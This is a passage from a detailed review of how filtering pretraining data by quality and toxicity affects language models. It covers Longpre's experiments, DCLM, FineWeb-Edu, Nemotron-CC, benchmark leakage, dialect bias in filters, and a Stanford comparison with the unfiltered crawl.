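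- **Writing toxic text.** They used RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. The models had no fine-tuning for this test, and Perspective scored the output.

The table shows the results for C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on all of it.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text |
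|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Inverse quality (best text removed) | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity, scores above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity, above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
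| Toxicity, above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity, above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity (scores below 0.06 removed) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| C4's original blocklist | 79% | not reported | −1.8 | −25.6 |

The blocklist reduced toxic writing about as much as Perspective did at the 0.7 threshold, but it deleted 21% of the text rather than 14%.

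### Quality filtering and question answering

The mildest quality filter, which removed the worst-scoring 9% of C4, raised the average question-answering score the most, by 2.5%. Stricter filters raised it less, but a model trained on only 46% of the corpus still did slightly better than one trained on all of it.

The gains varied by subject. With the mildest filter, scores rose by more than 6% on academic and biomedical questions but by only 1.2% on questions about Wikipedia text. Scores on questions about books fell at every threshold, by 2.2% with the mildest filter and 6.7% with the strictest. They rose by 2.1% when the researchers removed the best text instead. The classifier favours text that resembles books, so this result is odd, and Longpre and colleagues call it perplexing. The books category contains only one set of questions, which makes its scores less reliable than the others,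 but a fall at all four thresholds is unlikely to be chance.

The science results are also hard to predict from the quality scores. In the Pile, the same classifier gave medical papers, other academic papers and computer code each about a third of the average quality score. A developer who used it to filter those sources would throw away a lot of specialised text. But deleting the lowest-scoring pages from C4 improved the science results, evidently because those pages were of little use for science questions.

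### Why quality filtering made output more toxic

Text can be both well written and crude. In the Pile, books had 1.9 times the average quality score and 3.5 times the average toxicity. Their toxicity was high because many contain strong language and erotic scenes. In C4, the most toxic documents had slightly better quality scores than average. A quality filter therefore tends to keep them and delete advertisements and keyword lists, which are seldom abusive. As a result, toxic text makes up a larger share of the filtered corpus.

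This explanation is incomplete, because the inverse quality filter also increased toxic writing, by 9.7%. If well-written but crude text were the whole cause, deleting the best-scoring text should have reduced toxic writing. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for both results. The quality filter may have removed harmless text such as advertisements, and the inverse filter harmless text such as encyclopedia-like pages, but the study didn't test this.

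The size of the increase is also uncertain. The paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, without explaining why they differ. On prompts about gender, race and religion, one set has a toxicity rate of 3.4% and the other 3.9%. The table uses the lower figure as the baseline for the quality filters. With the other set, the increases for the four normal quality filters would be 3–6% instead of 7–11%.

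The evidence is stronger for the harmless prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 41.8% for the unfiltered model in both sets, and between 44.0% and 46.0% for the models with quality filters. The mildest toxicity filter removed only 2% of C4, so the model trained on what remained is nearly a repeat of the unfiltered one. It scored 41.9%, which suggests that the unfiltered model's score wasn't low by chance. Quality filtering therefore probably increases toxic writing slightly.

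### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Toxicity filtering had a much larger effect on what the models wrote. The strictest filter cut the chance of a toxic continuation on a harmless prompt from 41.8% to 19.8%. In the earlier experiments at DeepMind, stricter filtering also lowered the rate without bringing it close to zero.

The same filter made the models worse at recognising toxicity. Given one toxic and one harmless text, the model trained on unfiltered data ranked the harmless one as more toxic about 11% of the time, averaged over the four test sets. With the strictest filter, that rose to 16%. Most of the extra errors were on DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to trick automatic detectors. In its hardest round, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while it fell by less than two percentage points on the other two collections. Fine-tuning each model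 for 10,000 steps on labelled examples didn't make up for what the filter had removed from pretraining.

Deleting the least toxic text had the opposite effect. The resulting model made about 10 errors per 100 pairs and beat the unfiltered model and all the models with normal toxicity filters on every test set. It also generated more toxic text than any other model trained on C4. But the model trained with the strictest quality filter recognized toxic text equally well, so recognition doesn't depend only on how much toxic text is in the training data.

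This trade-off matters because platforms use language models to find abuse, and developers may want models to check their own or other models' output. Longpre and colleagues recommend using pretraining to improve recognition and later methods to reduce toxic output. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives this approach some support. Adding toxic text made base models more toxic, but once researchers steered the models' output, those trained with toxic text were less toxic than those trained without it.

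However, the strictest filter halved toxic writing and lowered performance by only about 5% in recognizing toxicity and 3% in question answering. A developer who plans to release a base model without later training to reduce toxic output could reasonably accept those losses.

### Removing whole sources

In another experiment, the researchers sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and, for each group, trained a model on the rest of the data. The table again gives percentage changes from the model trained on the full Pile.

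| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal text and patents | 9% | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
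| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Chat logs, subtitles and emails | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The size of a group alone doesn't explain the effect of removing it. Code and mathematics made up almost a fifth of the corpus, and removing them hardly changed the average, but none of the questions required programming. Books made up 7%, and removing them lowered the average by 2.7%. Removing books also reduced toxic writing more than removing any other group, which fits their high toxicity scores. Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the text, raised toxic writing by 4.2%.

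Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. The researchers suggest that the web already covers most of the topics in these questions. Many of the questions also come from school science exams, and physics preprints help little with those. The legal disputes over Common Crawl and pirated books therefore concern the text that contributed most in this test.

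The researchers also trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year that the pretraining text was older or newer than the test material. Fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test material didn't remove this loss.

### Chance differences between runs

Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The smallest changes to the corpus give a rough idea of this variation. Removing the chat logs, subtitles and emails, about 1% of the Pile, lowered scores on web questions by 3.7% and raised those on academic questions by 3.5%. Removing so little text probably didn't cause such large and opposite changes. The overall average moved by only 0.4%, because it covers many more questions.

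Results for one subject are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across several models. The differences in average score between the three stricter quality filters are too small to interpret. The 4.8% drop in the average without Common Crawl is probably real. The decline with toxicity filtering is probably real too, because the average fell each time the researchers tightened the threshold.

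The recognition scores need similar caution, because the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by almost two points on one test collection, which is as much as several of the filters changed the score. But recognition fell steadily as the researchers filtered the Pile more strictly, with a drop of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.3.

### One classifier as filter and judge

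Longpre's study used Perspective both to select text for deletion and to score what the models wrote, so some of the 52% reduction could come from Perspective's errors. Welbl and colleagues had human raters check their results, but Longpre's study has no such check on its toxic-writing scores. Its question-answering and recognition tests don't rely on Perspective, so the evidence for the drawbacks of toxicity filtering is stronger than the evidence for its benefit.

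A developer also can't take a threshold from one paper and expect the same result. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the tokens in Longpre's C4, but in DeepMind's experiments only 0.6% of C4's pages scored that high. The DeepMind team used the finished C4, from which the blocklist had already removed many crude pages. Toxic documents are also about two and a half times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of tokens than of pages. Even together, these differences probably don't explain the fortyfold gap.

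Outsiders are unlikely to be able to settle this. Longpre's team couldn't release its models or code because of restrictions at the organisations involved. Jigsaw announced in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it would stop accepting new requests to use the service in February 2026, before closing it.

### Small models and short training

By current standards, the models were small and trained on little text. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B, which has fewer than half as many parameters, on about 200 times as many tokens. Longpre's team also fine-tuned its models before most tests, whereas people now usually give a model instructions without training it for the task first.

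Larger models may react differently to the same corpus. The age of the training text affected the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but the researchers found no clear effect in models with 20 million parameters. *DataDecide* (2025) tested more directly whether small models could identify the best corpus for a model with 1 billion parameters, using 25 corpora and 14 model sizes. Whether they could depended on the task. Predicting results on ARC, a set of school science questions, took relatively little computing, but results on SocialIQA, which tests common sense about people, were hard to predict at any size. Longpre's average includes both tests. The largest models in *DataDecide* had only 1 billion parameters, so it can't show whether either result would hold for a leading model today.

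### Deleting toxic sentences and deleting harmless ones

Toxicity filtering seems to have lowered question-answering scores mainly because of which text it removed, rather than how much. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller corpus may be the cause, since every filter removes text. But the quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%.

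The length of training supports the same conclusion. Each model trained on 185 billion tokens. The three mildest toxicity filters all left more than that, so those models trained on as much unrepeated text as the unfiltered model. The strictest toxicity filter left 137 billion tokens, so that model went through its corpus about 1.35 times. The strictest quality filter left only 103 billion, so its model made nearly 1.8 passes, yet it still outperformed the unfiltered one.

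A direct test would delete the same amount of harmless text and compare the results. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery ran this control on a much smaller scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). They used the corpus from the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition to train good models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard or read by the age of 13. The corpus contains children's books, film subtitles, transcribed speech and Wikipedia articles. Automatic classifiers flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these and found that the vast majority were correctly flagged, including some with slurs and aggressive sexual remarks.

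The researchers trained one model after deleting all the flagged sentences from its data and another after deleting the same number of harmless ones. To measure stereotyping, they gave each model pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it, and counted how often the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model would do so half the time. They also tested the models' grammar and basic knowledge of the world.

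Both deletions made the models slightly worse at grammar and world knowledge, by about the same amount, so the loss in this experiment came from having less text. Only deleting toxic sentences clearly reduced stereotyping. In a third version, a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences to be harmless. Ability improved slightly, but stereotyping fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried over some of the larger model's biases.

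The finding about ability may not apply to Longpre's models. Trhlik and colleagues trained theirs for about 20 passes through a tiny corpus, so removing 3% of the sentences removed 3% of everything the models could learn from. Longpre's models trained on less than one full pass through C4. The BabyLM models also fill in missing words rather than write continuations, so the experiment measured stereotypes, not abusive output. Trhlik's team repeated their gender-balance experiment from several random starting points and got similar results, but they don't report repeats of the toxicity test. A full training run took about 30 GPU hours, so repeating the test would take little compute. The same control at the scale of Longpre's study would require training several more 1.5-billion-parameter models on 185 billion tokens each.

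## DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and classifiers that score quality

The quality filter in Longpre's experiments, which favoured text like Wikipedia and books, improved question answering only slightly and probably made toxic output a little more common. Two corpora released in 2024, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, use different definitions of a good page, and their makers report larger gains. Each contains only about a tenth of the text that had passed the older rules. Much of the evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects from school mathematics to law, where random guessing scores 25%.

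### DCLM's word-based classifier

DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, is the name of a contest to filter training data and of the corpus that its organisers entered. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) released 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text and a fixed training recipe. Anyone could propose a filter, and because every model was trained with the same recipe, differences between the models would come from the data.

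To build it, they applied the rules behind RefinedWeb, removed duplicates and then trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5 (a collection of instructions with answers, mostly written by models) and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages that had passed the earlier rules. The classifier runs on fastText, the program FineWeb uses to detect languages, and scores a page only by the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains. The team kept the top-scoring tenth of pages, which left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool.

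This simple classifier beat more elaborate methods. The researchers tested models with 1.4 billion parameters using a "Core" score, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The score was 27.5 without any classifier and 30.2 with fastText. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most, as a search engine might, gave 26.1, lower than the score with no classifier.

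The choice of good examples made a larger difference, as the team found with models of 7 billion parameters.

| Examples of good text | Pages kept | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
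| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

These models trained on only 138 billion tokens, so their MMLU scores are all close to guessing and the Core scores are the better guide. A model of the same size trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, including some code and mathematics, reached 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

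### FineWeb-Edu's graded pages

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, with one point added for each criterion a page met. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school so that it wouldn't favor technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a small model to predict Llama's grades. An existing model with 110 million parameters turns a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a grade. They fitted the formula to 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Its F1 score was 0.82 for predicting whether Llama had given a page at least a 3. The small model accepts at most 512 tokens, so the grade for a long page reflects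 only part of it.

FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages graded 3 or higher, which contain 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, about 9%. The researchers trained their usual small test models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, the school science questions, from 46% to 57%. They chose 3 as the threshold because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.

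The filter also gave FineWeb-Edu a larger share of pages on teaching, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

Models trained on DCLM score higher on MMLU than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens of each dataset, the DCLM model scored 50.8% and the FineWeb-Edu model 37.3%.

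### The ratio behind the score

DCLM's classifier estimates how likely it is that a page came from the good examples and not from the ordinary crawl. Write $p_{HQ}(x)$ for the probability of page $x$ in the good (high-quality) set and $p_{LQ}(x)$ for its probability in the crawl (the low-quality set). If the classifier trains on equal numbers of pages from both, Bayes' rule gives the score that an ideal classifier would output:

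$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+1}, \qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

The score rises with $r$, so sorting pages by score is the same as sorting them by this ratio. As Nait Saada and colleagues point out, to score highly a page must therefore closely resemble the good set and also be unusual for the web.

Suppose the good set contains many chatty answers to everyday questions and a few step-by-step explanations of how vaccines work.

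| | Chatty answers | Vaccine explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the good set | 8% | 2% |
| Share of the crawl | 4% | 0.2% |
| Ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The good set has 4 chatty answers for every vaccine explanation, and the crawl has 20, but the vaccine explanations rank higher. If the developer keeps everything above 0.6, both kinds stay, at the crawl's ratio of 20 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the chatty answers, so neither threshold reproduces the good set's mixture.

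FineWeb-Edu's small model predicts a grade and doesn't compare two collections, so the formula doesn't directly describe it.

### Better benchmark results, worse prediction of the good set

Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether real filters behave this way. They started with RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and five good sets, including DCLM's. For each good set, they trained a classifier, kept various top-scoring fractions of the corpus, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered data. They then measured the models' loss on the good set and their accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier ARC questions.

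Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, but for four of the five good sets, the model's loss on the good set fell at first and then rose. If the accuracy gains came from finding text like the good set, that loss should have kept falling. For two of the four, some of the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Accuracy and loss improved together only for the fifth set, which was made of ARC-Easy questions.

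To find out why, the researchers sorted one good set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering got stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom part, which looked most like ordinary web text. So the classifier in effect filters the good set as well as the crawl. This seems to help with exam questions, because further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on the whole set didn't.

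The researchers also tried selecting web pages to reproduce the good set's mixture. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers, this gave a lower loss on that set than classifier filtering did, but worse benchmark results.

In another experiment, web text selected by a classifier was better training material than the good set the classifier had learned to recognise. OpenOrca is too small for pretraining, so the researchers used it to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated that selection as a new, practically unlimited good set. They trained a second classifier to recognise this set and kept the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on the new good set scored 50.1%, and one trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%. Both sets were filtered web text, so the experiment also compares a mild filter with a strict one. It doesn't show that web pages would outperform an equally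 large supply of careful human writing.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filters work mainly by removing bad text. A page that resembles the bulk of the crawl, much of which is noise, gets a low score even if it closely matches the good set. When they mapped the pages by content, the kept pages were far from the discarded ones but not especially close to the good set. On this view, a small good set is more useful for training a filter than for training a model, because the crawl is more varied. One of DCLM's results is consistent with this. Replacing a third of the training mix with Wikipedia, books, papers and code raised the Core score from 23.7 to 25.9 for a model trained on C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for a model trained on DCLM.

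"Noise" may be too broad a word for what the filters remove, though. If high-scoring text were cleaner in every respect, training on it should also help a model predict messier text. This mostly held when the researchers made bad text by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on less shuffled text were better even at predicting more shuffled text. It did not hold for quality scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted even the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the scores mostly reflect style and subject.

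### Similarity to the benchmarks

If the scores reflect style and subject, filtered text may raise benchmark results because it resembles the benchmarks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a crude version of this idea in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They trained models of 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and measured how closely each corpus's word frequencies matched those of eight benchmarks. On all eight, the closer a corpus's match, the more accurate the model trained on it. FineWeb-Edu came first on the science and knowledge questions and DCLM on two tests of everyday situations. C4, the oldest and least filtered of the three, came first on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which asks about practical tasks.

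The corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so the researchers also filtered DCLM itself, keeping the pages whose words best matched seven benchmarks. Accuracy on those seven rose every time they tightened the filter. Accuracy on four other benchmarks fluctuated with no trend.

Unlike DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers, this filter targeted the benchmarks directly. But it shows that a higher average score can come from a closer match to the chosen tests, without any general improvement. That may be enough for a developer who wants a model to answer science questions, but the average score is a poorer guide for a model that has to do many other things.

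### Wikipedia-like style

A classifier could also reward the way a page is written more than what it teaches. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but keep the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

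| Classifier | Average grade, original | Average grade, rewritten | Rewritten pages that newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7%, not 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps only about 9% of the text. The average grade rose in all 26 subject areas tested separately.

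Some of the increase may be deserved, since a reorganised page can be easier to learn from. The researchers didn't check how accurately the model preserved the original information. They asked students to grade 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. This suggests that the small classifier scores pages too high partly because it was trained to reproduce the Llama model's scores. But the researchers chose pages on which rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

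Experiments in other languages leave the same uncertainty about style. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French web pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on those pages scored higher on average than one trained on pages chosen by a French classifier. The Nordic classifier can't have depended on French vocabulary, so it must have learned something more general. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether that was meaning or formatting.

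### The language of wealthier places

Writing style varies with where people live and how much schooling they have, so a filter can favour some groups of writers without anyone intending it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which was trained to tell ordinary crawled pages apart from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and compared each newspaper's average score with census data for its area.

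Papers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but the separate effects were small. With the other factors held constant, the score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Papers from fully rural counties scored about seven points below those from fully urban ones. Together, these factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

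Subject matter affected scores much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces with "I" or "you" scored five points lower than those without. The comparison between schools didn't control for subject, so part of the gap may come from what students in different places chose to write about.

When the researchers scored about 17,600 news articles with the filter, they found no significant difference between reliable and unreliable outlets, which makes the filter's preference for some writers harder to defend. In essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

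This study predates DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and its results may not apply to them. DCLM's good examples include thousands of informal Reddit posts, which could reduce the penalty for "I" and "you". Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse than models trained on all of FineWeb at predicting tweets in African-American English and posts on Reddit and 4chan, so the loss seems to affect informal writing in general.

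### Leaked benchmark questions

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on public websites, where a crawler may collect them. A model that has seen the answers in training can score well without understanding the subject. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English models from the research institute Inria, tested whether quality classifiers make benchmark answers more likely to end up in training data. The researchers hid 35 benchmark questions with solutions among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

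DCLM's classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. This is unsurprising, because DCLM's good examples also look like short questions followed by clear answers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier ranked the questions high too, though less consistently. If all the leaked questions survive a filter that keeps the top 10% of pages, as DCLM's does, their share of the corpus rises tenfold, or twentyfold if the filter keeps only the top 5%.

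The researchers also searched the training data of two earlier models from the Allen Institute for AI. They found exact matches for 1% of MMLU questions in OLMo 1's data and 24% in OLMo 2's, which included DCLM. Some matches are weak evidence of a leak, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but so did Gaperon's own model, and Mistral 7B, from another company, scored 5.4 points higher. Those two models may have been trained on the same leaked questions, or the matched questions may be easier.

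Li and colleagues had already tested the effect of leaks more directly by removing the MMLU questions and answers they could find from DCLM and training the model again. Its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so those passages weren't responsible for DCLM's advantage. Reworded copies could have escaped the search, but even deliberate leaks had a limited effect when Godey and colleagues mixed whole test sets into the last stage of training. The test sets made up three quarters of the text in some runs, and the models became competitive with others of their size but not far better.

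Gaperon's own classifier scores text on accuracy, clarity and grammar, and it doesn't rank exam questions at the top. Gaperon models trained on its selections did poorly on benchmarks, so a developer choosing a filter by benchmark score alone would have rejected it. But when another language model judged the models' prose, they tended to beat their competitors in both languages.

### Nemotron-CC and the discarded 90%

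Discarding nine tenths of the text also leaves too little for a long training run. The Nvidia paper *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) notes that about 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 1 trillion distinct tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. Matching the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would take 15 passes through DCLM's distinct text, and returns diminish after about four. How strict a filter should be therefore depends partly on how much compute a developer has.

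Nvidia's researchers first compared the pages that DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers chose. In one snapshot, the two classifiers together rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but both chose only 10% of them. Filtering with one classifier therefore discards many pages that the other would keep.

Nemotron-CC combined DCLM's classifier with two new ones trained on educational grades. Each classifier sorts all pages into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a page gets the highest of its three numbers. In a test on 13 snapshots, the combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone. Models trained on this larger selection did at least as well on average as models trained on the smaller ones.

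They also stopped applying the older heuristic rules to pages that the classifiers rated highly. The rules had been deleting 18% of the high-quality text. With the exemption, a model's MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%.

Finally, a 12-billion-parameter model rewrote low-quality pages in Wikipedia-style prose to remove errors and clutter. It also turned high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, so that the training data would present the same knowledge in different words. The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, 4.4 trillion from distinct web text and 1.9 trillion from rewriting.

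The researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, with 73% of the text from the corpus under test.

| Corpus | Distinct web tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, all of it | 4.4 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 0.6 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

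The 5.6-point gain over DCLM on MMLU came from training on only the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, which combines strictly selected text with half a trillion tokens of question-and-answer pairs. The full corpus only matches DCLM, but it has more than four times as much distinct text, so it can supply a much longer training run. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3%. The average difference across all ten tests was only half a point.

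Some of the generated pairs are multiple-choice questions, so the best part may also give a model practice in MMLU's format. A separate test suggests that rewriting contributes little to the MMLU score. When Su and colleagues replaced four of eight repeats of the good pages with rewritten versions, MMLU rose by 0.2 points and the average by 0.9. Rewriting the poor pages raised the average by 1.5 points but lowered MMLU by 1.1. They suspect that the rewriting model introduced errors, but they didn't check the rewritten text for accuracy. A quality classifier couldn't make that check, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting a page in Wikipedia style is enough to raise its grade.

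## A Stanford comparison of filtered text with the raw crawl

A strict filter improves the text but leaves less of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested which dataset produces the best model when compute is unlimited, so that a developer can train a model of any size for as long as it keeps improving. In their experiments, the unfiltered crawl produced the best model. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and the "lesson" is that filters people design at small scale eventually perform worse than simpler methods that use more compute.

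### Finding the best loss for each dataset

FineWeb's and DCLM's makers gave every corpus in a comparison the same model and the same amount of training. The Stanford researchers instead looked for the lowest loss that each dataset could produce:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\ \ell(D, M, N)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of training tokens and $\ell$ is the model's loss on separate test text. $N$ can be much larger than the number of tokens in $D$, because the model can train on the same text many times.

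Common Crawl is too large for university researchers to run this search on all of it, so the researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool of 240 trillion. They applied five filters to the sample, so that each filtered version kept the same share of the raw text as it would at full scale.

| Version | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
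| Raw sample | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages that a classifier labels as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, doubling the length of training from one run to the next. They compared the models mainly by their average loss on three collections of English text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the language-model-generated Cosmopedia. The experiments took more than 20,000 hours in total on H200 chips, Nvidia's successor to the H100.

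### Small models and large models

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, had a higher loss when trained on the raw sample than on text from any of the four looser filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing after 100 billion training tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and this happened earlier in training as the models got larger. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text had the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37.

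Part of the reason is repetition. A training run of 10 billion tokens goes through the raw sample about 15 times, the RefinedWeb version 115 times and the DCLM version 700 times. By then a large model has little left to learn from the filtered text and starts to memorise it. The DCLM version is tiny, at 14 million tokens, so the researchers also tested a larger one. It had 100 million tokens, about seven times what the filter kept from the sample, but the raw sample still gave better results.

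It is harder to explain why the English-filtered text did worse than the raw crawl. The filter removes 72% of the tokens, and all three test collections are in English, so one would expect the removed text to be useless. Either text in other languages teaches a model something about English, or the filter also discards a good deal of useful English. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

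If anything, the test text favoured the filters, since C4 and FineWeb-Edu are both filtered datasets. The researchers also tested the models on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SocialIQA. The scores were much noisier than the losses but followed roughly the same pattern.

### Random strings and shuffled words

To find out how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to the training data. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took additional crawled pages and shuffled the words within each page. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text, so only about a tenth of the pages were intact.

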